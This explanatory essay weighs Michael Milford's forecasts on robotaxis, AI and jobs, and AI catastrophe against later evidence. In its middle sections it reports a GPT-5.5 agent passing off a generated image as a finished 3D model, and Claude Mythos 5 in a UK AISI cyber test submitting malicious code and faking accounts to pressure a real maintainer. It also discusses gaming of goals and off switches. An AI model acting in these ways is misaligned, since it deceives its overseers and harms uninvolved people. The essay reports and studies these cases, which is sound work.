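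Companies are keen to start. Information Age's *Waymo wants to bring its robotaxis to Australia* describes Waymo's request for a confidential briefing with the federal transport minister. Dudley-Nicholson's *Self-driving car forecasts speed up after Tesla launch* reports that speakers at a transport summit in Brisbane thought driverless cars could be on the roads in time for the city's 2032 Olympics. Customers may take longer to persuade. *Is Australia ready for a robotaxi revolution?*, by the market research firm Fifth Quadrant, reports a survey in which only 35% of Australians were willing to use a robotaxi.

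Milford never said that the fleets in his 2017 forecast would be in Australia. If he had, he would probably have been wrong, or right only about a small trial. His 2024 estimate looks reasonable for Australia, but the immediate obstacle is the law rather than economics. He had told SBS that a lot depended on it.

### When to wait

In July 2026 Milford told Della Bosca that there was often "nothing wrong with the much-derided fast follower mindset". A fast follower lets others take the early risks and adopts a technology soon after they have shown that it works. He was especially wary of rushing infrastructure decisions, because digital technology changes much faster than anyone can build. For example, a developer who leaves out parking in the expectation of robotaxis can't easily add it if the robotaxis arrive ten years late.

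Australia has in effect followed other countries on driverless cars, and it has benefited. Its officials can study hundreds of millions of miles driven elsewhere, and they plan to adopt a technical regulation that a United Nations forum agreed in June 2026. They can also anticipate side effects such as empty trips. Researchers at RMIT University warned that autonomous vehicles could produce many of these, according to Fifth Quadrant, and California now has figures on them.

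But waiting may mean more people die in crashes. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over four million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. Tesla claims that bringing Australia's law forward from 2029 to 2027 would save hundreds of lives and bring more than $10 billion in benefits. But Tesla sells the cars, and an industry association did the modelling. Hundreds of lives also seems far too many for a service starting from nothing, unless the modellers counted benefits many years ahead.

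Milford's own views supply a better argument for starting early. If AI needs representative data, somebody has to collect it on Australian roads, and a small local trial could do that at limited risk. He also argues that AI brings only limited returns until an organisation changes how it works, so an organisation that waits for proof before starting those changes will be a slow follower. His advice therefore works best for things that can be bought late, such as vehicles and software, and worst for local testing and staff training, which take time even when others have gone first.

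## Jobs, accidents and loss of control

In the 2017 debate that the Queensland Brain Institute reprints, Milford was more worried than Stratton about both jobs and a machine takeover. He was also more hopeful about driverless cars because he expected AI to become more capable, which is probably why he was more worried too.

### The argument about jobs

Milford argued that a significant fraction of jobs would probably come under threat over the coming decade, for two reasons. First, a job's exposure depends on how easily a machine could do the work, whether the job is blue-collar or white-collar. He doubted that anyone would build an effective plumber robot in the near future, for example, but thought that parts of the construction industry might change radically. Second, many jobs need only rudimentary emotional ability. He asked readers to think of a "disinterested, uncaring part-time hospitality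 worker" rather than their psychologist. A machine only has to match that worker, so "the bar for disruption is not as high as many think".

The hospitality example is weaker than it looks because even a bored waiter carries hot plates through a crowd, and robots remain poor at that kind of physical work. The second premise fits jobs that consist mostly of talking, such as answering a company's phones.

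Stratton thought most jobs would be safe for "probably several generations". His main reason was that AI had no common sense, so people would have to make any significant decision. His other reasons were economic. He pointed out that few people can afford a personal assistant, so a virtual one would mostly be a new service rather than replace anybody. People would still have to maintain the robots and clean the spots they missed. Cheaper goods would leave households with more money to spend on new kinds of entertainment. These economic reasons could hold even if AI acquired common sense, so they need to be tested separately.

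### What AI can do for a paying client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of Stratton's main reason. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

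The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, which seemed to support Stratton. Within eight months, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists the nearest rival at about 21%. Architects and animators make many significant decisions, and it is now very hard to defend the claim that AI will be unable to make such decisions for generations.

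The index also supports Milford's first premise. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models needed only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The time a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to its exposure to automation, and its prestige is probably no better a guide.

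The index is little help in assessing Milford's other claims. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that involve dealing with people, so their results don't apply to waiters or plumbers. They also made sure every brief contained enough information to complete the project. The projects are therefore closer to what Milford calls constrained tasks than much freelance work is, because freelancers often have to find out what the client wants.

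Cost matters too, since a use of AI becomes widespread only when it crosses a viability threshold. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that people charged on average. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget would lower that cost to about $363. The comparison is rough because the projects that agents complete may be the cheaper ones, and the client still has to pay someone to check the work.

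The evidence better supports Stratton's expectation that people would still have to clean up after the machines. Even the best agent fails on most projects. On one architecture project, a GPT-5.5 agent submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this. The agent's behavior resembles the "cheating" that Milford described to the army. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety gave two new models success rates more than double their true ones. But trained people can evaluate a project fairly quickly, so the need for a human checker may preserve only a small part of the original job.

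### From ability to unemployment

AI's ability to do a job does not show that anyone has lost that job. In *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, Trent Wiltshire and Hui-Ling Chang, writing for the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, judge that AI is more likely to augment workers than to replace them at scale, at least in the near term. They give no employment figures for this judgement, so it is weaker evidence than a study of payrolls would be. They also report the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that many companies are using AI mainly to replace workers and cut costs.

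The threatened workers they list include radiologists, lawyers and financial analysts, whereas earlier technologies mainly displaced lower-skilled workers. That fits Milford's point about white-collar and blue-collar work. His own comments to Della Bosca about building sites suggest that his hint about construction has been less accurate so far.

Milford's ten-year forecast ends in July 2027. It will be hard to judge even then, because he gave no number for a "significant fraction" and a job can be under threat for years without disappearing. He was broadly right about what AI would be able to do, but that doesn't settle whether employers will use it to cut jobs on a large scale. Stratton was wrong about AI's abilities, but his economic reasons could still prove correct.

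Milford described two possible futures. In one, the technology creates new types of jobs, as it has in the past. In the other, humanity gradually moves into a "Utopian society" in which people pursue science, art and sport at leisure. He expected the short to medium term to fall between the two.

Both scenarios end well, but the transition might go badly because people can lose their jobs long before new ones appear or anyone shares out the gains. Wiltshire and Chang point out that real wages stagnated for decades early in the Industrial Revolution, although living standards rose in the long run. They think mass unemployment is unlikely but want governments to plan for it, with options such as unemployment insurance linked to previous income. Milford's utopia would need something similar on a much larger scale, since people need an income to enjoy leisure.

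### How a useful system could cause a catastrophe

In the debate, Milford called a machine takeover "unlikely in the near future but possible". He thought the real danger was unpredictability, and he used healthcare to illustrate it.

Big technology companies might enter healthcare with systems that improve patients' outcomes but are too complex for anyone to understand every possible consequence. If good evidence showed that these systems would save thousands of lives a year, hospitals and governments would come under pressure to deploy them anyway. A system with a misspecified goal, meaning a target that fails to capture what people want, could then do harm by pursuing that goal. In the extreme case, which Milford called "far-fetched but not impossible", a worldwide network would decide to kill everyone "to optimise some misguided performance goal", and humans would be unable to see it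 making the decision.

In a milder hypothetical case, a system with the goal of reducing deaths among a hospital's patients could improve its score by steering the sickest people elsewhere. The hospital's figures would look excellent, and people might take months to work out why.

The pressure to deploy doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or careless. If a system would save 5,000 lives a year, delaying it for two more years of testing would lead to 10,000 preventable deaths. But evidence that a system helps on average is poor evidence about rare failures. A trial with 10,000 patients would probably miss a fault that affects one patient in a million, and a trial in a few hospitals couldn't reveal a fault that arises only when every hospital relies on the same system.

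The final step of Milford's argument is the weakest, because he doesn't explain how a healthcare network would get the means to kill everyone or why nobody would interrupt it. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect accidents, including large ones, but a much weaker reason to expect extinction.

Milford considered killer cyborgs like those in the *Terminator* films less likely because they would take a long time to develop, giving people several chances to stop. Software can spread much faster than hardware. People would presumably also be more willing to stop work on a killer cyborg than to switch off something that was saving their relatives.

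This is what he meant by the "illusion of 100% control" that comes with new technologies. In his healthcare example, people would naturally feel in charge because they had chosen the goal, tested the system and approved it, but they would not necessarily know what it would do.

### Motives and off switches

Stratton replied that AI systems were only tools, as likely to try to take over the world as a toaster. He expected people to build machines as intelligent as themselves one day, but he didn't think this was dangerous. He argued that evolution had made humans competitive and potentially treacherous, whereas designers could give a machine any motivation they liked, even a desire only to dismantle itself. They could also add a hidden off switch, separate from the machine's circuits, and a reflex that shut the machine down if it noticed the switch. He called such safeguards "trivial to implement"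 and saw no way that anyone could accidentally build a machine that tried to wipe out humanity.

Much of this misses Milford's point, because the healthcare network could do harm just by pursuing a badly chosen goal, without any treachery. An off switch is also useful only if people know when to press it, and Milford assumes they can't see what the system is deciding. Switching off a system that every hospital depends on could also kill patients.

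An incident in July 2026 offers a partial test of Stratton's reply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing AI models on a cybersecurity challenge that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that models also took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

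AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 runs. According to AISI, Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two involved an OpenAI model.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

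This is strong evidence against the first half of Stratton's reply. Developers train a modern AI model and then have to find out how it behaves, rather than installing a motive as an engineer installs a part. A model that can state that an action would harm people, and takes the action anyway, lacks the reliable motives that Stratton thought designers could simply choose.

The off switch worked better. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and there is no sign in its account that the model resisted. But by then the model had already acted against real people, so the delay was in noticing the problem rather than stopping it.

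One incident can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That figure should not be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The incident also provides no direct evidence about a machine that seeks to take over or kill people.

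A much larger search suggests that such events are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, mainly from the company's own testing and training. The scan found four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems and nothing else as serious. It did not cover the AISI incident. The true number could be higher, because an earlier, smaller search missed one of the four, and the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan's first stage flagged.

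Those four incidents illustrate Milford's "illusion" better than the AISI test does, because the people running the tests were mistaken about their own safeguards. In each case, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet.

### Regulation

Milford's clearest statement on regulation, in an interview with SBS, was about driverless cars rather than AI in general. He wanted laws that would protect Australians from "getting screwed over by irresponsible companies" without being so stifling that nobody would bring useful technology to the country. His team was working with Ford at the time, so he had some interest in avoiding overly strict laws.

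Few people would disagree with either aim, but Milford did not say what regulators should do when the two conflict. His healthcare argument implies that if good evidence of benefit creates the pressure to deploy too early, regulators need separate evidence about rare failures and must be willing to insist on it even when people die because of the delay. He doesn't appear to have drawn that conclusion in public.

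In July 2026 Milford told Della Bosca that he was both excited and "absolutely terrified" by AI. He added that it kept him up at night and also got him up in the morning, "at least from a professional perspective". He didn't say what he was afraid of. It could have been extinction, but it could equally have been unemployment or the speed of change in his own profession, so it's unclear from the remark how worried he is about catastrophe. The rest of the interview is about construction, infrastructure and leadership.

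### How his views compare with other experts'

Milford has not put numbers on the risks of AI, but 272 AI experts did in a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

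The table gives the average estimates for five risks. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Misalignment" means AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. The misalignment figure in the first column is calculated from the reported reduction.

| Risk | Without new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
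|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues describe these estimates as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) presents the results as at least a 10% chance of mass deaths, huge financial losses or the collapse of democracy, so a loss of $100 billion would count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues also note that forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

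Milford's extreme scenario is human extinction, so the survey's figures are not a fair comparison. In one of those tournaments, forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10–20% within three decades. Three of the five Australian experts in that article answered no to the title's question. Milford calls extinction "unlikely in the near future but possible", which is compatible with either estimate.

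Milford and the surveyed experts agree more clearly about causes. Both expect pressure to push companies into deploying AI before it is safe. Milford attributes this pressure to the lives a system could save. The experts emphasise competition, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit. The experts also assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers, governments and other regulators, which fits Milford's call for laws against irresponsible companies. However, he discussed what one country's laws should do, whereas Saeri and colleagues argue that some risks, including competition, may need international coordination.

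The experts' outlook on jobs was gloomier than Milford's two scenarios. They put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with practical safeguards. One expected automation to destroy jobs in some sectors while enriching those who own and control AI.

The greatest difference concerns deliberate harm. Everyone in Milford's healthcare scenario means well, but when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than picked any other risk. Stratton came closer than Milford to this concern in 2017, when he conceded that someone could build a machine without safeguards and use it for "nefarious purposes".
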